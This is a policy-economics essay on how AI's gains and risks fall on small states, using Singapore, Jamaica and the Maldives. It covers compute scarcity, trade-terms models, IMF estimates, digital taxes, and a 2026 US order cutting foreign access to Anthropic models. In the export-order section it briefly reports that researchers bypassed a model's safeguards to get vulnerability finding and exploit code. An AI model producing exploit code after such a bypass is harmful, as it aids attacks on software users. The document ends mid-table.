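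A shortage of compute still limits how many AI workers anyone can hire. According to Sacra's investor research report *Anthropic*, the company's profit margin fell in the third quarter of 2026 mainly because it had to rent $5 billion of expensive short-term compute. While compute is scarce, AI labour goes to the highest bidder, so a small state with a lot of capital can outbid a larger one without it. Small states are then held back less by their population than in the past and more by any shortage of capital.

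### Complementary inputs

There is a good argument that countries without a frontier developer will still keep much of the gain. AI produces little by itself. A company has to combine it with factories, manual work, experienced workers' know-how, supplier relationships and a trusted brand. Most of these inputs are outside the United States, which accounts for only about a quarter of world output. If rival developers undercut one another, AI becomes cheap and the owners of the other inputs collect most of the value.

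The evidence on prices and profits mostly supports this so far. *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution* (Fan and Nguyen, 2026) uses data on how people in different countries use Anthropic's models to estimate that AI saves working time worth $2.7 trillion a year, or 3.4% of GDP. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's annualised revenue was $80 billion in October 2026, about 3% of that sum. If all developers together earned five times as much, users would still keep about 85% of the value. This probably overstates the users' share, because a saved hour is worth its wage only if the worker does something useful with it.

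Developers are also competing on price. According to Sacra, Anthropic estimated that price cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, and its adjusted operating margin fell from 19% to 15%. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's filing for a stock market listing, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI in those months. Chinese developers add to the pressure with cheaper open-weight models.

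But a customer's bill can be large even when the developer's margin is thin. In the third quarter, 58 cents of every dollar Anthropic took in went to compute. Some of that paid for developing new models, and much of it reached American cloud companies and chip designers. A Singaporean bank cares about the total it sends abroad, whichever American company receives it.

The larger doubt is whether the price war can last. The market has few sellers, and they have committed to large amounts of spending. A survey of American companies from November 2025, cited in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, found that Anthropic alone received 40% of their spending on language models, although the firm that ran the survey is an investor in Anthropic. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports $630 billion of compute contracts, 70% of which the company can't cancel, and an amended filing a week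 later raised its total commitments to about $895 billion. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) notes that Anthropic needs annual revenue of hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup that spending. Low prices can continue if sales grow that much. Otherwise, some developers will probably fail or merge, and the survivors could charge more.

Even then, the sums are fairly modest. PitchBook (2026), an investment-data firm, calculated that Anthropic's $965 billion valuation in May implied revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. That is roughly 0.3% to 0.4% of today's world output, or about a tenth of the share that Fan and Nguyen's time savings represent. Users could pay several developers that much and still gain overall.

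### When AI replaces the know-how too

The argument from complementary inputs is weakest on know-how, because a model can learn how an experienced underwriter works, while a factory or a harbour stays where it is. According to Sacra, the consulting firm PwC used Anthropic's models to cut one insurance underwriting process from ten weeks to ten days, and PwC now sells such systems to its own clients. Once a consultant can install the skill anywhere, the country whose underwriters used to have it earns less from it.

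AI developers are also moving into their customers' businesses. Spellbook, a Canadian company, sells contract-review software and paid Anthropic for the model behind it. After Anthropic launched its own legal product, Spellbook moved much of its spending to OpenAI, according to a Forbes report that Sacra cites. Spellbook could switch because developers compete with one another, but its former supplier is now a rival. Singapore's plan to lead in applications carries the same risk of suppliers becoming competitors.

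Some inputs are much harder to copy, such as a deep-water port on a main shipping route, a banking licence that foreign regulators respect, a hospital's patients and their trust in it, and land. As with the weak links that hold back a single economy, the value should go to whatever stays scarce once AI is cheap. A small state that owns such inputs will keep a good share of the gain, while one that mainly sells skills will keep much less.

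### Korinek and Stiglitz on countries that sell labour

A poorer country could lose outright, even though the world as a whole gets richer. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, set out the mechanism in a short model. A developing country has only labour. It turns this into simple goods, sells them to rich countries and buys consumer goods with the proceeds. World output is

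*Y* = *K*^α × *L*^(1−α)

where *K* is capital of every kind, including skills, *L* is the world's raw labour, and α is the share of income that goes to capital. The price the country gets for its exports equals what one more unit of labour adds to output, (1 − α) × *Y*/*L*. Economists call the price of a country's exports relative to its imports its terms of trade.

A labour-saving invention raises α. This has two effects on the exporting country: world output grows, which raises the demand for its labour, but labour's share of output shrinks. Which effect wins depends on *k*, the amount of capital per worker in the world, measured in the model's own units. Firms adopt the invention if *k* is above 1. The exporting country loses if

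*k* < e^(1/(1−α))

With α at one third, the limit is about 4.5. So across a wide range, from 1 to 4.5, firms are right to adopt the technology and the countries that sell labour get poorer.

If *k* = 3 and α rises from one third to 0.4, world output rises by 7.6%, but the income of the country that sells only labour falls by 3.2%. Within one country, a government could tax the winners to compensate the losers, but Korinek and Stiglitz stress that no institution does this between countries.

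Korinek and Stiglitz also work out which countries lose once each owns some capital. With the numbers above and a small change in α, a country loses only if its capital per worker is below about a fifth of the world average. Singapore is far above that threshold, and most middle-income states probably are too. Korinek and Stiglitz add that people who own capital respond to higher returns by building more of it, which can raise wages again in the long run, unless a third input in fixed supply, such as land, absorbs the gain. In Singapore that input is land, and the state owns most of it, so the government would collect part of the gain.

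A population's age also matters in their account. Where the workforce is shrinking, people whose jobs AI takes over can retire. A country with a young population has to find jobs for everyone who leaves school, so by this reasoning Rwanda has more to fear than Singapore.

Their other argument is about rents, the profits a company earns because others can't compete with it. Software costs a lot to write and almost nothing to copy, so a few firms can serve the whole world, and the countries that host them could become "superstar countries". The 2026 figures only partly fit this argument. Each answer from a large model uses compute, so serving another customer is far from free. But fixed costs have grown beyond any seen in 2021, which keeps new competitors out.

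### The IMF's estimates

In the International Monetary Fund's main estimate, every group of countries gains. Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, used a model of the world economy that accounts for how much of each region's work AI can affect, how well prepared the region is, and whether it can get the technology. They ran the model with a high and a low assumption about how much AI raises productivity.

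| Region | Extra output after ten years, high assumption | Low assumption |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| Other advanced economies | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| EU and Switzerland | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| China | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Emerging economies in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| Emerging economies in Asia, with Russia | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| Low-income countries | 2.7% | 0.9% |

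Singapore fits best with the other advanced economies, whose gains are close behind those of the United States. Low-income countries gain half as much as the United States, so they fall further behind even though they are better off than before. In another run, where low-income countries and emerging economies other than China have only limited access to AI, the effect on growth in the United States is more than three times the effect in low-income countries. Better preparation in the poorer countries narrows the gaps but does not close them.

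The size of these gains depends on Cerutti and colleagues' assumption that AI will raise American productivity by between 1.5% and 4.3% in ten years. That now looks cautious, because it comes from studies done before AI agents could do much. The ranking of regions is probably more reliable than the numbers. A more serious problem for the question of who keeps the gains is that the model treats AI as a rise in each country's own productivity. No country in it sends a growing share of its income to a foreign developer, so it probably overstates the gains of every region except the United States.

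In the model, AI makes American schools, hospitals and other domestic services cheaper, and the dollar loses value, most of all against the currencies of poorer countries. This would hurt countries that export services, because a call centre that earns dollars and pays wages in local money would get less local money for each dollar.

In the IMF paper *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, Imam and Temple (2026) argue that whether poorer countries catch up depends less on getting AI than on being able to turn new knowledge into production. Using data from past decades, they estimate that economies with little education and skill would take about 65 years on average to leave the least productive group, compared with about 25 years for economies above a certain threshold. In another IMF paper, *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia*, Che, Xin and Yoshida (2026) find that well-prepared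 advanced economies adopt AI early and grow at once, while emerging economies wait and pay more for capital because the early adopters are investing so much. They expect this divergence to be temporary, though it could last a long time.

*Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies* (Bank for International Settlements, 2025) compares 56 economies and also finds larger short-run gains in richer ones. According to CADE's *World Bank says AI could accelerate development in emerging economies*, the World Bank estimates that generative AI could disrupt 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries and 14.2% in high-income ones, and concludes that the poorer countries have less to fear. Both findings follow from poorer countries doing less office work, which means that AI threatens fewer jobs there but also adds less to output.

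### Three kinds of small state

Singapore is the capital-rich hub. It scored among the top three of 125 countries on an IMF index of readiness for AI, with the United States and Denmark, according to Crowdfund Insider's *AI Expected to Impact 40% of Jobs Globally*. The ranking is an early one, but it measured things that change slowly, such as schooling, law and digital networks. Leicht and Ball (2026) argue in *The Race Worth Winning* that adapting frontier AI to government and the economy is the race in which middle powers can compete and even lead, and Singapore's strategy relies on the same idea. Singapore also sells directly to the AI industry. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026) listed countries in the technology supply chain among those benefiting from demand for AI.

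Singapore's position has two weak points. Foreign companies own a good part of the capital in Singapore, so some of the returns count towards its GDP but go to owners abroad. And much of what Singapore sells abroad is high-wage office work in banking, law, accounting and management. Firms automate where workers are expensive relative to machines, so this work is an attractive target. Licences, courts and long relationships protect some of this business, but the drafting and analysis behind it are much less protected.

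Small countries that export office work face the same problem and have less to fall back on. Jamaica's call centres and back offices employed roughly 50,000 to 60,000 people in the early 2020s by industry estimates, about 4% of the country's workers. Mauritius, with a population of 1.3 million, had around 30,000 jobs in information technology and outsourcing, and Fiji has a smaller industry that serves mostly Australia and New Zealand. Korinek and Stiglitz recommended call centres as a new way for poorer countries to earn export income, but warned that services that are easy to outsource are often easy to automate.

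To estimate roughly how tight the squeeze could be, suppose an American company pays $14 an hour for a Jamaican agent who handles six calls an hour, or $2.33 a call. An AI system that reads 200,000 tokens (the word fragments by which developers charge) and writes 5,000 per call would cost 45 cents on Anthropic's mid-priced model, Sonnet 5.5, at the prices Sacra lists. Speech software would add to that. At 45 cents, the company saves money by trying the AI first if it settles more than one call in five, ignoring the annoyance to customers whose calls it doesn't settle.

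The American company can buy that AI itself. The Jamaican firm contributes trained people who speak English and know the client's procedures, and those are the inputs that AI replaces. English should still make it easier for Jamaica and Fiji than for most countries to adopt the tools at home, since Fan and Nguyen found that AI use spreads beyond a small group of professionals more slowly where English is not an official language. In developing countries as a group, though, virtually all the value of AI use is still concentrated in that small group. For now, Jamaica is more likely to lose the export income than to replace it.

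Very small island administrations have a different problem, because they mostly buy AI and sell little that AI can do. Mohamed Shareef, a former minister of state in the Maldives, describes their position in *The real test of AI governance isn't in Brussels*. They need digital services, since no government can run a service counter on each of the Maldives' 1,190 islands. But a small state that wants a national digital identity system may find only two credible vendors, and the contract is negligible to a global supplier. The office that supervises data protection may have between one and five technical staff. In one of Shareef's examples, a minister has to choose between a foreign company's secret cyclone-prediction model and no early warning at all.

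Such a country can gain a great deal in absolute terms and still have almost no bargaining power. But the Maldives sells tourism, which Korinek and Stiglitz count among the exports that resist automation. If AI makes people elsewhere richer, they will take more holidays, and other countries cannot reproduce the Maldives' atolls. The Maldives may therefore keep more of the gain than a country with a larger and more modern export industry.

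### What a small state can tax

A country normally taxes a foreign company's profits only if the company has an office, staff or some other fixed presence there. An AI developer that serves Jamaican customers from data centres in Virginia owes Jamaica no tax on its profits. Suppose a Jamaican firm replaces staff who earned 100 with an AI service that costs 40, and the state taxes wages at 30% and profits at 25%. The state used to collect 30 from the wages, but now it collects 15 on the firm's extra profit of 60, and the 40 goes abroad untaxed. It recovers the difference only if the staff find other work.

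Korinek and Stiglitz argue that labour-saving technology cuts tax revenue from labour just when more people need support. They would shift taxes towards land, monopoly profits and other windfall gains. This would suit an ageing state in one respect, because Che and colleagues find that AI shifts income from young workers to older households that own assets. A tax on those assets would fall on people whom AI has made richer, but those people are also a growing share of voters.

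The simplest tax on the foreign service itself is a consumption tax. Since 2020 Singapore has required large foreign suppliers of digital services to charge its goods and services tax, now 9%, to consumers there. This brings in money reliably but takes little from the developer, because customers pay it and most businesses can claim it back.

A digital services tax applies to the company's revenue from local users. France introduced one of 3% in 2019. At Anthropic's adjusted margin of 15%, a 3% tax on revenue would take a fifth of the operating profit on local sales. How much of that the company would bear depends on its customers. If they have no alternative, it can raise its prices by 3% and pass the tax on to them. Existing taxes of this kind mostly cover online advertising and marketplaces, so a state that wanted to tax AI models would need a new law.

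A small state that imposed a digital tax would also need to be ready for a trade dispute. The American government found in 2019 that France's digital tax discriminated against American companies, and in 2020 it announced tariffs of 25% on French cosmetics and handbags, which it later suspended. India abolished its digital tax in April 2025. That June, President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its digital tax, and Canada dropped the tax two days later, the day before the first payments were due. In August Trump threatened tariffs and limits on access to American chips for countries that kept such taxes. In October Malaysia promised in a trade agreement not to impose one on American companies. Canada gave way within days, so a country the size of Jamaica is unlikely to hold out alone. The threat to restrict chips is most serious for economies that already depend on AI.

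Singapore's interests differ from those of its neighbours. Many technology companies sell to all of South-East Asia through a Singaporean subsidiary and report the profits there, so a digital tax in Indonesia would come partly out of profits that Singapore taxes. Since 2025 Singapore has also charged the largest multinationals a minimum of 15% on what they earn in the country. These profits and the minimum tax give it a stake in the present rules, which tax profits where companies book them. Korinek and Stiglitz want a global system that lets countries tax transactions within their borders, which would help Jamaica and might cost Singapore money.

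A state that can't tax a developer can still buy shares in it. GIC, which manages Singapore's reserves, was one of the two lead investors when Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026 at a valuation of $380 billion, and the state investor Temasek also took part. By May the shares were worth about 2.4 times as much. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund and the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX also hold stakes. These holdings are a partial hedge, because they gain most if developers charge high prices, which is when Singapore's firms and hospitals would be overpaying. Jamaica and the Maldives have no fund on that scale.

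## Dependence on foreign model providers

A Singaporean state fund that holds shares in Anthropic gains when Anthropic does well, but the shares would not keep a Singaporean hospital's AI system running if Washington cut it off. The damage from a cut-off depends on how much the user loses while the service is gone, how soon the loss begins, and how long a good replacement takes. A country is dependent on a foreign supplier to the degree that those losses would be large, quick and lasting. As a rough total:

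*loss* = *D* × (*R* − *B*) + *G* × (*C* − *R*)

*D* is the user's daily loss with no service, *B* is the number of days the user can carry on from stocks, and *R* is the day a replacement starts working. If the replacement is worse than the original, *G* is the daily shortfall and *C* is the day it becomes as good as the original. The first term is roughly what Keohane and Nye called sensitivity, and the second is vulnerability.

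Suppose an AI service is worth 100 a day to a bank, the bank cannot stockpile it (*B* = 0), and alternatives would take 180 days to catch up.

| Shortfall of the replacement | Loss if switching takes 10 days | Loss if switching takes 1 day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 a day | 2,700 | 1,890 |
| 40 a day | 7,800 | 7,260 |

A bank that has already tested a second model and can switch to it in a day avoids 30% of the loss when that model is nearly as good, but only 7% when it is much worse.

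In ordinary trade, a replacement usually works about as well as the original because it is the same good. The gas that Singapore bought elsewhere in 2026 burned as well as the Qatari gas, so only its price and delivery time were in question.

When a foreign vendor leaves, software installed on a company's own machines keeps working, though without updates. Cloud software, such as a payroll system on the vendor's servers, stops at once, and the customer may need months to move because its records and procedures are inside the system. Hosted AI also stops at once, but switching is easier because a program that sends requests to one model can usually send them to another after some rewriting and testing. Most of the risk with hosted AI is therefore in *G* and *C*.

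### The order of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding security flaws in software that the company kept it from the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave roughly 50 partner organisations access so that they could repair their code before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that these partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws. On 2 June the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* lists 14 of the countries, citing the Financial Times. The list is incomplete, but it includes the Netherlands, Switzerland and New Zealand and not Singapore.

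On 9 June Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against misuse, went on general sale, while Mythos 5, which had fewer, went only to a few Glasswing partners. *License to Model* (2026), a briefing by the law firm HSF Kramer, dates Mythos 5 to April, but the April model was the preview.

On Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to two of its models anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), and HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic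 announced it was shutting off both models for everyone, including Americans. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its older models stayed available.

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and rents it computing capacity. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI, said the bypass could make a cyberweapon work and that Anthropic had refused either to fix it or to withdraw the model, while Anthropic called the finding minor. In Anthropic's later tests, several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, according to the company's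 *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but Lutnick's letter gave no reason for the restrictions against which anyone could check it.

The government then relaxed the order in steps. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic's foreign staff and a list of named organisations use Mythos 5. The listed organisations were American ones that run or defend critical infrastructure. In his letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he kept the right to change the list "at any time" and left the controls on Fable 5 in place. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July, but its foreign Glasswing partners were still waiting for Mythos 5.

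On the day the controls ended, Anthropic committed to giving the American government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, telling it quickly about serious bypasses, and setting aside staff and a significant amount of compute for government research. The company also trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests. Foreign customers got the filter along with the model.

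Foreign governments had no part in the settlement. The leaders of the G7, a group of large rich democracies, met Trump and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at a summit in France while the order was in force. RUSI, a British defence think tank, reports in *Gatekeeping the Frontier* that they did not discuss the order. ASML's hold on chipmaking machines did not help the Netherlands, whose users lost Fable 5 when everyone else did.

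### What the order did and did not establish in law

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends privately to tell one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The department uses such letters fairly often to stop chip sales to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* found nothing new in the tool but called this order's breadth unprecedented.

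The letter cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence services in specific countries, such as China and Russia. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown says it knows of no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

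It is also doubtful that using a model counts as an export. Under American rules, giving a foreigner controlled technology or source code inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But somebody who types a question into Fable 5 receives an answer and never sees the model's parameters or code. The Commerce Department published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 saying that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have that power.

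The government could reply that access amounts to a transfer, because a rival can train its own model on enough of the answers, a practice called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak, because programmers can also reconstruct source code from a finished program with enough effort, yet the rules on foreigners inside the United States expressly exclude finished programs. The government could also argue that some answers, such as working attack code, are themselves controlled technology. Rozenshtein takes this argument more seriously, but it would support a ban on all foreign use only if the model's filters failed to stop those answers.

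Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. The controls ended a week later, and Anthropic never challenged them in court. The department therefore did not establish that foreign use of a model is an export, or that it may ban such use worldwide. Still, an American developer withdrew its best models within hours on one official's order. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told Congress in July that no other agency had reviewed the order and that none was required to.

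The legal doubts offer foreign customers little protection. Woodward and Rogoyski note in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access with no warning and no contractual remedy. Even if an American court ruled against the department, Congress could pass the bill that the House has already approved.

### Approval without an order

On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Officials had asked for this but not ordered it, according to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). In the same document, OpenAI objects to making the arrangement permanent because it keeps the best tools from users, including "global partners". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in early July that the administration had cleared a broad launch, which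 OpenAI set for 9 July, 13 days after the limited release. For the last days of June, the newest models from both OpenAI and Anthropic were closed to nearly everyone abroad, so a foreign bank that had signed up with OpenAI in case it lost access to Anthropic's models could not have used either company's newest models.

The American review of new models is formally voluntary. President Trump's 2 June executive order invites developers to show certain models to the government for up to 30 days before release, and states that it creates no licensing requirement. Officials completed the detailed framework in early August and have kept it secret. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that nobody outside the process knew which "trusted partners" would get early access, or whether any foreign government could be one. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking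 in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

Conner had earlier argued in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the review is voluntary in name only. No developer that watched what happened to Anthropic would lightly refuse a request. The think tank opposes Trump, but OpenAI's behaviour fits the argument. In *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, Constantin (2026) reported in July that the administration was dictating which companies could use the two developers' new models.

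A small state can at least read a published law, see which category it falls into and lobby to change it. If the framework is unpublished, a government may not learn that it has no access until a model is released elsewhere.

### What Singapore's government has answered

On 5 May, before the June order, Singapore's government told Parliament that it already had no access to Mythos and knew of no local bank that did (MDDI 2026). It said it did not count on getting each new frontier model early. It was working with partners who had the model, but acknowledged that without direct access it could not test Mythos itself and had to judge the risk from published evaluations and its contacts with developers.

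The ministry also played down the model's advantage, saying that GPT-5.5 already had comparable cyber security skills and that open models would probably reach the same level within months. Anthropic itself estimated in the Glasswing announcement that many other developers would have such models in 6 to 12 months.

After the order, Tiong also asked how far behind the frontier Singapore was willing to fall. The ministry replied on 7 July that frontier uses were a small part of demand and that export controls and geopolitics would shape access for the foreseeable future. It said Singapore should therefore make the most of the models it could still get. Singapore would diversify through partnerships with several providers and argue for an open AI ecosystem in international forums, but the ministry did not say how large a lag it would accept.

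In the loss formula, diversifying shortens *R*, but it reduces *G* only if the other providers' models are nearly as good and remain on sale. Two American providers would have met that condition for most of June, but not at the end of the month. A Chinese provider would have met it all month for ordinary work.

### The argument that dependence is dangerous

The argument that dependence on foreign model providers weakens small states assumes that the best models matter a great deal, that very few countries supply them, that the governments of those countries will restrict access to them, and that the substitutes are not good enough. If any of these assumptions is false, a small state has much less to fear.

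Singapore's ministry disputes that the best models matter. Woodward and Rogoyski broadly accept that they do, but concede that the danger lies mostly in the future, since basic security failings still explain most successful break-ins. The ministry's answer is about the share of demand, but a small share of demand can account for a large share of the value. A design firm may use a cheap model for 95% of its requests and still win its contracts on the other 5%. Losing access can also put a firm behind its competitors. If a bank in New York keeps a model that a bank in Singapore has lost, the Singaporean bank falls behind even though its older model works as well as before.

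The supply of AI models is less varied than it looks. Several American developers compete on price, and Chinese developers publish models that anyone can run. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that Chinese open-weight models handle about 61% of the traffic among the top models on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers choose between models. Those users probably care more about price than a bank or hospital does. Woodward and Rogoyski put the American and Chinese share of the computing power behind frontier systems at about 90%, and the cost of training a leading model is growing by a factor of two to three and a half each year. Only the American and Chinese governments can cut off the best hosted models, so a state unwilling to use Chinese ones depends on Washington.

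The June order is the main evidence that governments will restrict access. Elly Rostoum, a researcher at the think tank CEPA, concludes that the United States has shown that AI access is a foreign policy lever, and she expects allies to remember it. The best reason for doubt is that the restriction harmed American interests. The day after the shutdown, the Chinese developer Z.ai released an open model, GLM-5.2, and advertised that it would work across borders. Graylin and Rosenwasser add that Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised its customers to use open-weight models to keep control of their own fate. According to Rozenshtein, the government wanted a quick settlement because a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American industry.

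These costs probably explain why the ban lasted less than three weeks, but they did not prevent it. They also depend on foreign customers having good substitutes, since Washington would lose less by shutting out customers who had nowhere else to go. A state that believes substitutes fall short therefore has more reason to expect governments to restrict access, and vice versa.

The evidence on substitutes is mixed. By Anthropic's own tests, Kimi K2.7 could do what had alarmed the government about Fable 5, but a gap remains on harder work. In July, British and American government testers compared a newer open model, Kimi K3, with the best closed models on a simulated 32-step attack against a company network. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. Cyber attack is one of the areas where the gap is widest,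 and few workers in Singapore do anything like it. The fourth claim is therefore weak today for most office work, but it still holds for security and advanced research.

### Leicht's three causes of scarcity

The June order might have been a one-off, resulting from one report and a government already fighting Anthropic in court. But Leicht argued in *Cut Off*, written before the order, that access to the best models would become scarce for reasons of security, compute and politics.

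Developers have two security reasons to restrict access to their models. As models get better at dangerous tasks, developers and governments will want trusted defenders to have them first. Developers also lose money if competitors can distil a new model within months. Leicht estimates that the closest followers are 6 to 9 months behind the leading developers, and that part of the followers' success comes from distillation. The natural response is to check customers' identities and limit what they can do, and foreign customers are the hardest to check.

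Compute matters because an AI developer that is short of chips, unlike an ordinary software company, must take capacity from existing customers to serve new ones. Leicht thinks the American government may eventually want American firms to have priority access to American models, as some in Congress proposed for American chips.

The Trump administration threatens to withhold one thing in order to get another. Leicht expects that once officials control the release of models, they will use that control in disputes unrelated to AI. Trump's threat in August 2025 to limit chip exports to countries with digital taxes suggests how this could work.

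Leicht accepts that falling prices will soon let even poor countries afford today's best models, but argues that next year's best model will not be cheaper than this year's. OpenAI's prices fit both points. Its middle model, Terra, performs about as well as GPT-5.5 did, at half the price. Its flagship, Sol, costs $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, the same as GPT-5.5 did, judging by Terra's price. The price per token at the frontier therefore stayed level, contrary to Leicht's claim that it keeps rising. The price of a task may still rise, because Sol has a new mode in which several agents work on one task and use more tokens.

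The other reply is that developers want foreign customers and will fight for them. They do seem to want them. Anthropic announced plans to extend Glasswing much further abroad, and OpenAI publicly complained about the limits on its launch. Leicht answers that this desire is weaker than in other industries while chips are scarce, and Anthropic's costly short-term compute rentals support this claim. A simpler answer is that both companies wanted to sell abroad but stopped in June when the government told them to.

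Leicht's forecast has been only partly accurate. Leicht predicted that the security services would see a model first, followed by American firms and then a few trusted foreigners, while everyone else would wait months and many would get only limited products. Mythos 5 followed that order closely, but Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 did not, since the general public abroad had both by the second week of July. So far, the long wait has applied to models with few safeguards, while ordinary customers have lost weeks of access.

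Leicht mainly proposes that countries host American data centres on good terms in return for guaranteed access. A developer that broke the promise would lose the electricity supply to an expensive building. Hosting data centres takes land and energy, and Singapore has little of either.

### Four scenarios

The danger therefore depends a good deal on how far the substitutes lag and whether that gap changes. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2026) builds four scenarios from two variables, how fast the best models improve and the frontier premium, meaning how far the best systems are ahead of open or cheap ones. In the bargaining formula, the premium is the difference between *V*, the value of a deal with the supplier, and *a*, what the state can get without one.

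| Scenario | Progress | Frontier premium | What it means for a small state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Cheap models do nearly everything, and a cut-off costs little. The gains go to whoever puts them to use well. |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Everyone can get very capable AI. The threat comes from rivals that reorganise faster. |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | The best models go to approved countries and firms, and there is time to negotiate for approval. |
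| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | One or a few companies pull away, and access depends on what the producer state needs in return. |

Singapore's strategy works best in Adopt for Advantage, where models are cheap and improve slowly, so good schools, clean data and a capable civil service set countries apart. The strategy also does fairly well in Transform or Die, because a compact government can change direction quickly. That scenario is much harder on Jamaica, whose call centres would face cheap automation from every direction with little time to retrain workers.

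In Tiered Access, diplomacy matters more than technology. The Glasswing list was an early example, and it included Switzerland and New Zealand, which shows that a country does not have to be large to be trusted. Singapore appears to be absent, but this is only a mild warning because not all the countries on the list were named. A small state can improve its chances of access by securing its data centres and recording who uses the models, which addresses the security concerns Leicht describes.

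In the Chokepoint World scenario, Winter-Levy expects American agencies to increasingly restrict the best AI systems as the systems' military uses grow. Some countries may keep access because they hold a position in the supply chain that the United States cannot do without. The Netherlands and Taiwan hold such positions, while Singapore's share of chip production is useful but easier to replace. The Maldives has no comparable position, and its government would depend on whatever older or open models it could run. Winter-Levy argues that an indispensable position is valuable in almost every scenario, and most valuable in this one.

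The two variables are linked, as Winter-Levy acknowledges. Suppose open models always trail the best ones by six months. If the value of the best model doubles every year, the open model is worth 71% as much as the best one. If the value doubles every four months, the open model is worth 35% as much, and the premium more than doubles. Faster progress can therefore move a small state from Transform or Die to Chokepoint World even if the lag stays at six months.

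This makes Tiong's unanswered question useful. A government could measure the lag for the tasks its banks, hospitals and ministries do, and measure it again with each new model. If the best models start to improve faster while the lag stays at six months, the ministry's statement that capable models are already available for most uses will become less reassuring each year, even if Washington never restricts another model.

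## Access to computing power

A Singaporean hospital that switches to an open-weight model still needs compute to run it. It can rent chips in an American company's data centre in Singapore, rent them from the same company in Japan, or buy its own. These options work equally well on an ordinary day but differ in who can stop the service.

### Location, use and control

A country can host, use or control computing power. It hosts the computing power on its territory, whoever owns it. It can use whatever computing power its firms and agencies can rent or buy, at home or abroad. It controls the computing power that its own government or firms could keep running, for users of their choice, even if a foreign government objected.

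The computing power a country's companies can use can differ greatly from the amount located in that country. Chinese companies cannot freely import the best American chips, but they can rent them. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast from January 2025, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was one of the largest customers of Oracle's and Google's clouds. Malaysia, by contrast, had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, Patel estimated, but foreign companies run most of it.

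*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) examines how much AI compute is on a country's territory, which countries' companies own the data centres, and which supply the chips. It covers nine cloud providers that together hold about 70% of the world market. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that the researchers found 132 clusters of data centres with AI chips in 33 countries, including 26 in the United States, 22 in China and 27 in the European Union. American companies run 87 of these clusters, Chinese companies 39 and European companies 6, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI*. At most 26 of the American-run clusters are in the United States, so American companies run at least 61 of the 106 clusters elsewhere, or 58%.

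Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries have AI clusters that are both on their territory and run by their own companies. This count leaves out smaller providers such as Singtel, Singapore's largest telecoms company, which rents out Nvidia chips. It also gives small and huge clusters equal weight, which makes computing power look much less concentrated than it is.

| What is counted | United States | China | Source |
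|---|---|---|---|
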